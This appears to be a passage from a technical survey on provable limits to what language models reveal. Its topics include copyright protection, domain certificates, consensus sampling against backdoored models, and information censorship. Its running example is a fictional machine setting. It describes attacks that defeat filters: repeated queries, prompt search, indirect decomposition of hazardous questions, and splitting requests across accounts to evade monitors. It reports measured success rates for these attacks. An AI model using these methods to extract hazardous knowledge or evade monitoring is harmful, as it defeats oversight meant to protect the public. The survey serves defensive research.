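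A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can return one bit at a time, correctly 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A questioner who asks for each of the 14 bits about 2,000 times, or 28,000 times in all, and takes the more common answer for each bit would recover the full setting with 99% confidence. Cohen adds that a model could hide the same signal in realistic text instead of random bits.

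The guarantee allows this because it covers each answer separately. Over n answers to separate prompts, the factors multiply and the total allowance grows to nk bits. Anchored Decoding has the same limitation, since its budget resets with each answer. A similar problem arose in court when authors sued Google for showing snippets of their books in search results and argued that users could piece the snippets together. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain that the court rejected this argument only because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked some pages entirely.

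Both of Cohen's models are contrived, and no developer would train one. They prove that near access-freeness doesn't rule out copying, but not that ordinary models copy in these ways. Cohen accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in "many natural settings".

Simple repetition needs no perverse model, since a 1% chance per answer becomes 63% over a hundred independent answers.

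### The VA3 experiments

Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023), in *VA3*, tested repeated queries on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They used two collections, one of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures and one of general web images, and chose five target images for each to stand for copyrighted works. They split each collection in two, added copies of a target to one half until it made up 1% of that half, and fine-tuned a model on each half. The system under attack generated each picture with one of the two models, chosen at random, then filtered the pictures with a version of CP-k.

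The attacker used four kinds of prompt: the target's original caption, a description written by an image-captioning tool, words that an automatic search matched to the image, and a prompt found by a search designed to defeat the filter. This last search needed access to the weights of both models. The table shows how often an automatic similarity detector found a copy of the target in a picture that had passed the filter. The filter accepted 5% of Pokémon pictures and 10% of web images.

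| Prompt | Pokémon, 1 try | Pokémon, 100 tries | Web images, 1 try | Web images, 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.40% | 13.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Image description | 0.84% | 22.84% | 0.84% | 34.84% |
| Search for matching words | 1.32% | 22.80% | 0.08% | 38.04% |
| Search against the filter | 8.52% | 77.36% | 2.64% | 56.12% |

Without the filter, the original caption produced a copy about half the time in both collections. The filter therefore works well against a single ordinary request, but much worse against a persistent attacker. When the filter accepted half of the web images instead of a tenth, the strongest prompts succeeded in 95.92% of attacks.

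Five graduate students broadly agreed with the detector when they looked at accepted pictures for one target from each collection. They judged 0.6% and 0.4% of the pictures from single tries with the caption to be infringing, compared with 83.0% and 42.4% of those from repeated tries in which a program chose among the other prompts.

Repetition also has limits. If every Pokémon target had the average 8.52% chance per try, a hundred tries would almost always succeed, but they succeeded only 77% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder to copy than others. With the original caption, even 500 tries at the web images produced nothing, because repetition can't raise a probability of zero. The proof in *VA3* therefore assumes that every try has a fixed minimum chance of success, whatever happened on earlier tries.

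Cohen objects that the filter was not really CP-k. The original method fixes a threshold and discards every answer above it, even if that leaves none. Li and colleagues instead accepted the least suspicious 5% of pictures, however suspicious those were. The published proof does not directly cover this version, but the difference seems fairly small because Vyas and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the median or some other percentile. Cohen still considers the experiments strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, and finds the success rates for single tries more informative than those for repeated ones. The prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects, yet the most successful kind produced a copy about one time in twelve.

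Another of Cohen's objections matters more for hazardous knowledge. The attacker in *VA3* already has the target image and picks the closest match to it from a hundred pictures. Someone who wants the Corvane setting has nothing to compare the answers with. A hundred answers that include the right one may be little better than a list of guesses, unless the person can test them on a press. But wrong guesses tend to differ. If the model gives 4719 in 1% of its answers and spreads the rest evenly over the other settings, then in a thousand answers 4719 should appear about ten times, while few other settings appear more than twice, so the questioner can pick the most common answer.

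An attacker with the weights doesn't need tailored prompts or repeated queries, because running one of CP-Δ's two models alone removes the protection. Running the large model alone does the same in Anchored Decoding.

### Tainted models and clean rooms

Cohen responds to these failures with a stronger definition, which starts from a kind of model that any useful guarantee should exclude. A training method is tainted if there is one fixed way of using its models that, for every dataset and every work in it, turns the work's ideas into a copy of something in the dataset more than 99% of the time. The way of using the model is fixed before anyone chooses the data, so the user can't have known the copied text, and it must have come from the model. Near access-freeness allows both of Cohen's artificial models, even though both are tainted.

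The replacement is called clean-room protection, after a practice in the computer industry. To build a compatible product without copying a competitor's, a company gives its engineers a description of what the competitor's product does but never shows them the product itself, so any similarity in the result is a coincidence.

Cohen imagines a clean room for each copyrighted work, where the user has a model trained on data without that work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every clean room, the chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work is at most β, whatever else the user has seen. The same limit applies to works not represented in the data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any work with the real model. The definition covers everything the user does with the model, including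 asking many questions and editing the answers.

Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is golden, meaning that for any copyrighted work, it contains at most one item that is either the work itself or derived from it. A golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. Vyas and colleagues used the term differently, for a small dataset that people have checked for unlicensed material.

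The proof is short. In a golden dataset, removing everything derived from a work means removing at most one record, so differential privacy limits the change in any outcome to a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Adding up the chances of copying each of the N copyrighted works represented in the data, and allowing β for all other works, gives

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

The factor N makes this hard to satisfy. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 × 10^−9, even if δ were zero. Cohen gives a figure of about 10^−6 for this example, which seems to leave out the factor e^5. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10^−6 or 10^−9, which would make the original figure comfortably achievable but the corrected one borderline. Cohen acknowledges that nobody, including the user, can check a user's β.

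### Golden datasets and hazardous facts

A golden dataset is hard to build even for copyright. Cohen thinks one with tens of thousands of items would be feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to pretrain a general model "hopeless". Experts would have to compare items and decide whether they derive from the same work.

The condition is stricter for hazardous facts. If two laboratories independently discover and publish the same method, neither paper derives from the other, so a golden dataset can include both. But a model could learn the method from either paper. The equivalent condition for hazardous knowledge would be that at most one record reveals each fact, in any wording or language, and that a model can't infer the fact from the other records. Common facts don't meet this condition. Cohen notes that the guarantee still covers any work that meets its condition, even if other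 works don't, and the same would be true of a secret that occurs in only one record.

The rest of the definition applies less well to hazardous knowledge. An untainted model can still be unsafe, because it can explain every hazardous procedure in its own words without copying anything. In the test for tainted models, the user even starts with the work's ideas, which for hazardous knowledge are what the model must not reveal.

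Clean-room protection also applies only to people who are trying not to copy. Someone looking for a dangerous fact would willingly repeat it if they found it elsewhere, so they are not blameless by Cohen's definition and the theorem does not cover them. Differential privacy still limits their chance of learning a secret that occurs in only one record, but this limit does not depend on the clean-room definition.

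Cohen sees more promise in fine-tuning, where tens of thousands of documents can be enough. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own reports could check that each secret appears in only one report and then train privately, but this would not protect anything the model learned in pretraining.

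## Certificates that hold for every prompt

Under near access-freeness, the limit on an answer's probability changes with the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proposed a limit that is fixed for each answer, whatever the prompt. They call it domain certification because they designed it for chatbots with a single purpose. For example, a health service's chatbot should answer questions about symptoms but not about tax fraud.

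### Atomic and domain certificates

The developer first divides all possible texts into three groups. The target domain contains the answers the chatbot is meant to give. The forbidden set, F, contains off-topic text that could do harm or that someone might want to extract. A love poem might belong in F, for example, because people who use a medical chatbot to write poetry run up the developer's costs. The remaining texts are off-topic but harmless, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times.

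Write M(y | x) for the probability that the system answers prompt x with text y. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A prompt can be any string of tokens, including a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. A domain certificate is a single number that works for the whole forbidden set:

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F.

Here ε is a probability, unlike the ε of differential privacy. It must be at least as large as the largest atomic certificate in F, but the sum of the certificates can exceed it.

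### How VALID works

The method, called VALID, uses a large general model, L, and a small guide model, G. The developer trains the guide only on permitted text, and the guide scores each answer without the prompt.

1. The large model draws an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The program computes L(y | x), the large model's probability of giving that answer to the prompt, and G(y), the guide's probability of producing the same text with no prompt.
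3. If log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the program discards it and draws again. After T failed tries, it declines to answer.

This is close to the CP-k method, with the guide as the safe model and a threshold that grows with the answer's length. Suppose the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens in permitted text and 0.01 to tokens in forbidden text. The log ratio is then 1 bit per token for permitted text and 3.3 bits per token for forbidden text, so a threshold of 2 bits per token separates them at any length. A fixed threshold on the total would not separate them, because 20 permitted tokens add up to more bits than five forbidden ones.

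The guarantee follows from step 3. For a given answer and prompt, if the check fails, the system never returns that answer. If the check passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and L(y | x) is also the chance that the large model proposes y on any one try. With at most T tries,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit. An attacker can make the large model more likely to write a forbidden text, but once the text's probability under that model exceeds 2^(kN) × G(y), the program always rejects it. Emde and colleagues give the example of "The cow drinks milk". When asked to repeat this sentence, the large model is almost certain to write it, so the program rejects it. The program may accept the same sentence in response to a vague question about animals, because the large model was unlikely to write it.

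If the guide assigns an average probability of 0.01 per token to a 50-token forbidden text, G(y) is 10^−100, or about 2^−332. With k = 3 bits and T = 1, the limit is 2^150 × 2^−332 = 2^−182, or about 10^−55. Five tries raise the limit only fivefold. Like Anchored Decoding, VALID protects only a hosted service.

### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics.

| Permitted topic | Large model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden test texts |
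|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews, a language-inference test, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Other news topics, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

With k set so that the program wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the forbidden texts on each of the three topics had an atomic certificate below 10^−10. In the medical test, the certificate for the median forbidden text was about 10^24 times lower than Llama's probability of writing that text in reply to an ordinary question. For 99% of the texts, it was at least two million times lower.

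A domain certificate reduces usefulness more because it depends on the worst text in the set. On medical questions, the system wrongly rejected 15% of permitted answers at a certificate of 10^−5. The score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that level and to 47.7% at 10^−10. These scores count a question as correct if Llama picks the right option and the program accepts the test's own written answer, so they don't measure the quality of answers the system writes itself.

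Results were much worse on the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam. The score was 14.1% with a certificate of 10^−10 and only 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing. The guide was trained on questions about research papers and gave many ordinary exam answers a low probability. Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved wrongful rejections for k above 2.

The guide can't replace the large model. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

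### The sum over all wordings

For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a domain certificate of about 10^−9. The service answers about 315 million requests a year, so this certificate is enough if there is only one forbidden text. With a thousand forbidden texts, each at the limit, the certificate would allow about 315 forbidden answers a year.

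Hazardous knowledge can be worded in far more than a thousand ways. To limit the chance that the model reveals it in any wording, the developer would have to add up the atomic certificates of every text that reveals it. Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. In the 50-token example, the sum would reach 1 with 2^182 wordings, which takes only about 12.5 choices at each token. A model that spread its answers evenly over that many wordings could reveal the dangerous content every time without violating any certificate.

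The certificates for all forbidden texts of N tokens add up to 2^(kN) × T times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. This factor is so large because the threshold grows with length. Drawing many samples from the guide can't practically show that the total probability is small enough. For 50 tokens and k = 3, it has to be well below 2^−150, or 7 × 10^−46, but a billion samples without a single forbidden text would only show that it is probably below about 3 × 10^−9.

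The medical experiment shows that forbidden answers can pass in practice. With one try, an answer passes the check if its certificate is higher than Llama's probability of writing it. When Llama wrote its own answers to the off-topic questions, with k again set to reject 10% of permitted answers, at least a tenth of them had certificates more than 10^8 times higher than that probability. The certificates still held, because each answer was only one of a huge number that Llama could have written.

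The tested texts are also a small and rather easy sample of the forbidden set. For the medical chatbot, Emde and colleagues reasonably removed topics such as bacteria, infection, antibiotics, immunology and the Black Death from the forbidden texts, because these count as medicine. But these are the topics closest to biological weapons. The experiment shows that the guide can separate medicine from geography, but not whether it can separate safe biology from dangerous biology.

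### A narrow chatbot and a biology assistant

The certificate for a given text depends on how predictable the text is under the guide. With k = 3 and one try, the limits for a 50-token text are as follows.

| Guide's average probability per token | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 × 10^−55 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 × 10^−20 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 × 10^−5 |
| 0.125 or more | none |

A railway company's customer-service chatbot would probably be near the top of the table. Its guide would learn from approved replies about tickets and refunds, so it would assign very low probability to almost every technical term in a laboratory protocol. The company would also lose little by rejecting unusual answers.

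A general biology assistant needs a guide that has learned laboratory vocabulary, quantities and the usual order of steps. A dangerous protocol uses mostly the same language, so its certificate could easily be in the bottom rows. A smaller k would tighten the limit but reject more legitimate answers. In the medical test, a k of 5.35 best separated permitted from forbidden texts. At that k, the certificate becomes vacuous once the guide's average probability reaches about 2.5% per token.

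Even a good guide might not distinguish a dangerous procedure from a harmless one that differs by a single ingredient or temperature. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may fail to separate sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings. The developer would also have to keep hazardous knowledge out of the guide's training text, which requires much the same search for dangerous documents as the secret-protecting versions of differential privacy do.

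Short facts are a problem even for a narrow chatbot. Suppose a repair shop trains a guide on conversations about the Corvane press, with the setting removed. If the guide starts one answer in a hundred with a number and then guesses each digit, it gives the bare answer "4719" a probability of 10^−6. With four one-digit tokens and k = 3, the chatbot's probability of giving that answer is limited to about 0.4%. But a full sentence might add 16 predictable one-token words, each with a probability of 0.5 under the guide. The whole answer then needs 29 bits and has an allowance of 60, so there is no limit. The predictable words use only 16 of the 48 bits they add to the allowance, which leaves 32 for the secret.

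The guarantee holds for every prompt because answers are scored without the prompt, but an answer's meaning can depend on the question. Emde and colleagues note that "Once a year" is a fine answer to a question about tax returns and terrible advice about how often to shower. The guide rates "No" as harmless even when the question was whether the Corvane setting is above 5,000, and 14 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to find the setting. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to restate the question in its answer, which would help if it did so reliably.

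### Later certificates

No later certificate appears to guarantee, for every prompt and every wording, that a model won't reveal hazardous knowledge, unless some other model is already safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) comes closest. Its method draws an answer from one of several models at random, then compares the probabilities that each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. After R rejections, it declines to answer.

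For any prompt and any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The set can include every paraphrase, so there is no need to add up separate bounds for each one. If two of three models can only guess the Corvane setting and the third always gives it, then with s = 2 and R = 4, the chance of revealing it is at most 0.04%. If all three models learned the setting in training, the bound no longer limits that chance.

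Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in one model, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. They also warn that language models may agree so little on long answers that the program usually declines. Their experiments used synthetic data and images, not dangerous knowledge. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious card number in its pictures. The program never returned one of those pictures, and it declined 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it always gives an answer, but declining is often the best response to a dangerous question.

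Another approach, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), works on one prompt at a time. It explores the model's most probable continuations and runs a checker on each complete answer. The total probability of the answers that pass is a lower limit on the chance of an acceptable answer, and 1 minus the total for those that fail is an upper limit. These limits are only as reliable as the checker, which might be a simple text search or another language model.

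Wadhwa and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. They mainly proved that prompts were risky, and found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also proves lower limits on the chance of harmful output. Like an audit, such limits can't show that a model is safe.

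Statistical certificates cover many prompts by testing a sample. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer claim by claim as the model writes it, and goes back to rewrite any claim that a safety classifier flags. It then uses the results on test prompts to calculate an upper limit on the average risk, as scored by the classifier. In tests on two collections of harmful requests with adversarial text added, it kept the risk below a target of 10%. Even with no risk found on 1,000 test prompts, the formula gives a limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only if future prompts resemble the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to write prompts that don't.

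*Lumos* (2025) is the most relevant to dangerous topics because it includes a specification for questions that try to elicit catastrophic information. It too relies on sampled prompts, and its bounds are often loose. In one set of results for ten prompts, each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, the median certified chance of a safe answer from Llama 3.2 3B was between 57% and 100%. For three of the prompts, Qwen3 4B had at most a 21% chance of answering safely.

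Other certificates depend on stronger assumptions or protect something else. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt, and assumes that enough changes will usually break an attack. That assumption suits attacks that append a fragile string of characters, but not a persuasive request in plain English. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that answers are safe with probability approaching one if a program solves a certain optimisation problem, but this still requires a measure of what counts as safe. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) guarantees that the output contains no long quotation from a protected collection, but deliberately preserves the facts.

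## Limiting what a questioner can learn over many answers

Certifying each text separately does little to stop someone from working out the Corvane setting through yes-or-no questions, because each answer is harmless by itself. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al.) instead limits how much a whole series of answers can change a questioner's beliefs, so it protects the knowledge itself rather than a particular passage or document.

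### Forbidden outputs and forbidden conclusions

Most safety tests assume what Glukhov and colleagues call a security adversary, who wants the model to give a forbidden answer. Each prompt has a set of forbidden answers, and the attack succeeds if the model gives one of them. Anyone can check whether it succeeded by reading the answer.

An inferential adversary wants to become confident of the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not any output looks forbidden. Suppose a model reveals that the Corvane setting is an odd number between 4,700 and 4,720. The reply doesn't contain the setting, but it cuts 10,000 candidates to ten. A jailbroken model may also write a fluent procedure that is wrong, or that the questioner already knew. That output counts as a success for the security adversary, even though an inferential adversary would gain nothing from it.

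### Measuring the change in belief

Let p₀ be the questioner's belief in the right answer before the conversation and p₁ the belief afterwards. The impermissible information leakage (IIL) is

IIL = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by the final belief gives 0.03 bits for the first and 2.9 bits for the second. The table shows what happens as someone with no prior clue learns the digits of the Corvane setting one at a time.

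| Digits known | Belief in 4719 | Logarithm alone (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The last digit accounts for more than nine-tenths of the IIL, although it narrows the possibilities no more than the first did. That weighting is reasonable if a wrong guess has serious consequences, but someone with a press to experiment on could try the ten remaining settings.

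The expected leakage is the average leakage over all the answers the model might give. If a question has several dangerous answers, the formula adds up the leakage for each. Unlike mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, the formula does not count a questioner's growing confidence in harmless conclusions.

A censorship mechanism is any program that replaces the model's distribution of answers to a prompt with another distribution. It is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a collection Φ. Here ε is an amount of information, unlike the ε of differential privacy.

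### Adding up the answers

Nobody can check every set of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem for mechanisms that limit each answer separately. Write p for the questioner's starting belief, Y_j for the j-th question and answer, and H_j for the record of the first j. If every single answer leaks at most ε, then

leakage(H_k) ≤ kε + Σ I(Y_j; H_{j−1} | p), summed from j = 2 to k.

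The sum is the dependence term, which measures how much the earlier answers would help someone who already knew the secret predict the next one. If the setting fully determines each answer, as it does for "Is it above 5,000?", the term is zero and the leakage is at most kε.

Now suppose one answer gives the press's pressure rating as 3,519 and another explains that the setting is the rating plus 1,200. If every rating and every difference seemed equally likely beforehand, and the numbers wrap around after 9999, neither answer alone reveals anything about the setting. Together they reveal all 13.3 bits, and the dependence term is also 13.3 bits. The term depends on whether each answer follows from the secret alone. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that it vanishes when a model's answers are deterministic, but this model could give the same two answers every time. An inferential adversary looks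 for facts that reveal the secret only when combined, so the term may be largest when the danger is greatest.

The weighting in IIL causes another problem. Suppose a service answers only two questions, one about the first two digits of the setting and one about the last two. Each answer alone raises the questioner's belief in 4719 to 1 in 100, which by the definition leaks 0.07 bits. The dependence term is zero, so the theorem's limit for both answers is about 0.13 bits. Together they leak 13.3 bits, a hundred times as much.

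The theorem does hold for mutual information, which averages over all the settings that the questioner considers possible. By that measure, each pair of digits carries 6.6 bits, and adding the pairs gives the correct total. A developer who wants to add up leakage across answers should therefore limit mutual information, even though this also penalises answers that reveal only harmless information.

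The theorem also assumes that the questioner fixes all k questions in advance, but the attacking program in the paper's experiments chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

### Randomised response

Glukhov and colleagues give one mechanism that meets the limit, adapted from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The program returns the model's answer with probability t, and otherwise returns a safe reply such as a blank. If L is the largest expected leakage from any single question, then

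t = min(ε/L, 1).

For example, revealing the answer to a four-option question leaks 2 bits to someone who considers every option equally likely. With L = 2 and a limit of 0.1 bits per question, t is 0.05, so users receive only 5% of answers. Ten questions then leak at most 1 bit, provided that the dependence term is zero.

The theorem limits the average leakage, but the leakage is very uneven. Someone who asks the same question ten times has a 40% chance of getting the full 2-bit answer at least once and a 60% chance of learning nothing, for an average of 0.8 bits. After a hundred tries, the chance of getting the answer is 99.4%, and the theorem's limit of 10 bits exceeds the 2 bits there are to learn.

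The answer to an open question about the Corvane setting can leak 13.3 bits, so t falls to 0.75%. Even then, someone who asks roughly 400 times has a 95% chance of learning the setting.

The calculation assumes that a safe reply reveals nothing. This is true of a blank reply if a random draw alone decides when to send it, but not if the program blanks only dangerous answers. For example, if the service answers "no" to "Is it 4720?" but returns a blank for "Is it 4719?", the questioner can infer that the number is 4719.

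A model can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave five leading models a secret word and tested whether they could keep it out of their writing. The word never appeared, but the choice of topic, imagery and setting gave it away in up to 79% of tests. Models told to actively hide the word steered so far from it that the avoidance was detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. These secrets were in the prompt, not the training data, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an evasive reply reveals nothing.

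### What harmless users lose

Two theorems describe the cost. The first concerns randomised response. If a blank is worth nothing to an honest user, then

usefulness with the mechanism / usefulness without it = t.

At t = 0.05, the service gives a blank answer 95% of the time when it uses the mechanism, so it loses 95% of its value on those questions. This includes harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, because the theorem sets t from the worst question anyone could ask and applies the same t to every question.

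The second theorem covers every mechanism that limits each answer to ε. Let u be an honest user's uncertain belief about some question and Y the service's answer. Then

I(u; Y) ≤ ε + inf [H(u | p) + I_harmless(p; Y)].

The left side is what the honest user learns. H(u | p) is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the harmful question would still be about the answer to the honest one. The last term is what the answer reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question. "Inf" takes the lowest value over all harmful questions and all beliefs in Φ, so the harmful question closest to the honest one sets the limit.

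Suppose a repair technician and a saboteur both want the Corvane setting, and every possible setting counts as dangerous. Knowing the setting fully answers the technician's question, so H is zero, and so is the last term. The technician can learn at most 0.1 bits per answer, the same as the saboteur. The mechanism has no information about why someone is asking. The same limit applies to anything that follows from the setting, such as whether it is above 5,000.

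If the technician instead wants to know which of eight cleaning fluids to use, and the choice is unrelated to the setting, H is 3 bits and the limit is 3.1 bits, so the limit has no effect. Randomised response would still withhold 95% of those answers. A mechanism that could detect unrelated questions might do much better, but the theorem gives only an upper limit and doesn't show that such a mechanism exists.

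*SNEAK* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in a game where a model has to hint at a secret to an ally without revealing it to a rival. Messages that clearly identified the secret for the ally also tended to help the rival, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. The problem is harder for an open service, which cannot tell the ally from the rival.

### Leakage on the WMDP questions

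In the experiments, a small model acted as the adversary and questioned a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took the small model's probabilities for the four options of a WMDP question as its beliefs, and recorded them before and after the questioning. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, had flagged as unsafe, and skipped any for which the small model already gave one option a probability near 1. Llama Guard also screened the larger model's inputs and outputs, and another program checked for jailbreaks.

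The researchers compared indirect questioning with PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak that they adapted to seek a direct answer. Each attack had up to six exchanges, and they ran the indirect attack five times per question. The table gives the mean IIL with its standard error, and the average number of times the filters flagged something per attack.

| Small model and attack | Biology | Chemistry | Flags (biology / chemistry) |
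|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, indirect | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Indirect questioning leaked more in all four comparisons and triggered the filters less often. The difference was statistically significant except for Mistral on chemistry (p = 0.317). The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so a score of 0.95 could mean that an adversary's belief rose from 25% to about 67% (if the unit is bits) or 81% (if it is nats).

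For the later conference version, Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions, including some on computer security, with four target models and three adversaries. Indirect questioning again leaked more on average. It worked about as well on a version of Llama after an unlearning method had cut its biology score from 81.9% to 44.2%, though the team had not tuned the method for Llama. The attack often failed on purely factual questions, which nobody can answer by reasoning from other facts. A bare number like the Corvane setting may therefore be easier to protect from inference than a conclusion that follows from textbook biology.

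Like any audit, these experiments give only a lower bound on leakage. They show that the threat is real, but they tested ordinary filters rather than the proposed defence, randomised response.

### Whose beliefs, and which questions

The guarantee covers only the starting beliefs in Φ, which someone has to choose. In the experiments, these beliefs came from a small model, but a trained biologist would start with very different ones.

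Φ can't cover every possible questioner. Someone who gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion gains 30 bits on hearing it, which lowers t to 0.3%. If Φ includes beliefs that give the right answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero, the worst-case IIL is infinite and the service can never answer. Mutual information stays finite because it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

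An expert who is already 90% sure of an answer gains only 0.15 bits from having it confirmed. The measured added risk is small, but the confirmation may be what persuades the expert to go ahead.

Information censorship also requires the developer to specify the forbidden questions and their dangerous answers, though it doesn't need the list of hazardous documents that the secret-protecting versions of differential privacy do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) starts from a similar goal, that a monitor should stop a series of messages once some of them together add up to a harmful aim, but calls it naive because the set of harmful aims is "unknowable in advance".

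### Estimating the worst case

To set t, the developer needs L, the most that any prompt could leak to anyone in Φ. No known method can search all prompts, and testing finds only the worst of the prompts tried. If the true worst case is 20 bits but the developer estimates 2, every limit will be ten times too high.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated how much information each answer leaked for seven models and compared it with the number of queries that attacks needed. Attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, break safety rules or recover articles the researchers had made the models unlearn. When attackers adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leakage per answer roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the service showed only its answers, about a hundred when it also showed token probabilities, and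 a few dozen when it revealed its full reasoning. A service can therefore easily slow attackers down by hiding its token probabilities and reasoning.

For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a minimum number of queries from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

N ≥ ((1 − error) × log₂ K − 1) / I,

where I is the leakage per query. Finding the Corvane setting with 95% reliability at 0.1 bits per answer takes at least 117 answers. The paper's simpler formula, log₂(1/error)/I, can't hold for every secret. One truthful "yes" settles a yes-or-no question with certainty and leaks one bit, but at an error of 0.1% the formula requires ten queries.

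The estimates of I are lower bounds, obtained by training a small network to predict an attack's success from the model's replies. If an estimate is too low, an attack appears to need more queries than it does, and a developer who relied on that estimate would allow too many questions.

The worst case is easier to define for one narrow fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an optimal adversary who uses a model's harmless outputs to infer the answer to a yes-or-no question about its hidden context. The analysis assumes known probability distributions over the models and contexts, and nobody has such a distribution for everything a model learned in training.

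### Several accounts, several models

A limit of ten questions per account restrains only people with one account. Someone with 40 accounts could ask the 400 direct questions that would probably reveal the Corvane setting. A developer could limit the total for all users together, but the users of a popular service would reach that limit almost at once.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about detecting this kind of misuse, not bounding it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, but a weak model that asked GPT-5 indirect questions got 50.6% right.

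The study then tested detectors, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A safety classifier trained on examples of these attacks scored 0.76 when it judged each prompt separately. Keeping each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judging them together raised this only to 0.79. The same change raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 when a larger model was the judge. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless questions. The method also assumes that the service can trace all of a person's questions to one identity.

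Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and asks a language model to examine any suspicious group. They hid cyberattacks, each split across several accounts, in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% caught by an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms. With only ten times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%. The researchers conclude that it helps but doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide the connections between accounts. *Magnet* (2026) also looks for misuse across sessions, by tracking the capability a user accumulates.

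Limiting conversation length may help less than the composition theorem suggests. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured leaks of private information between AI agents over 20 turns. The average share disclosed rose from 2% to 32%, but 60% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns.

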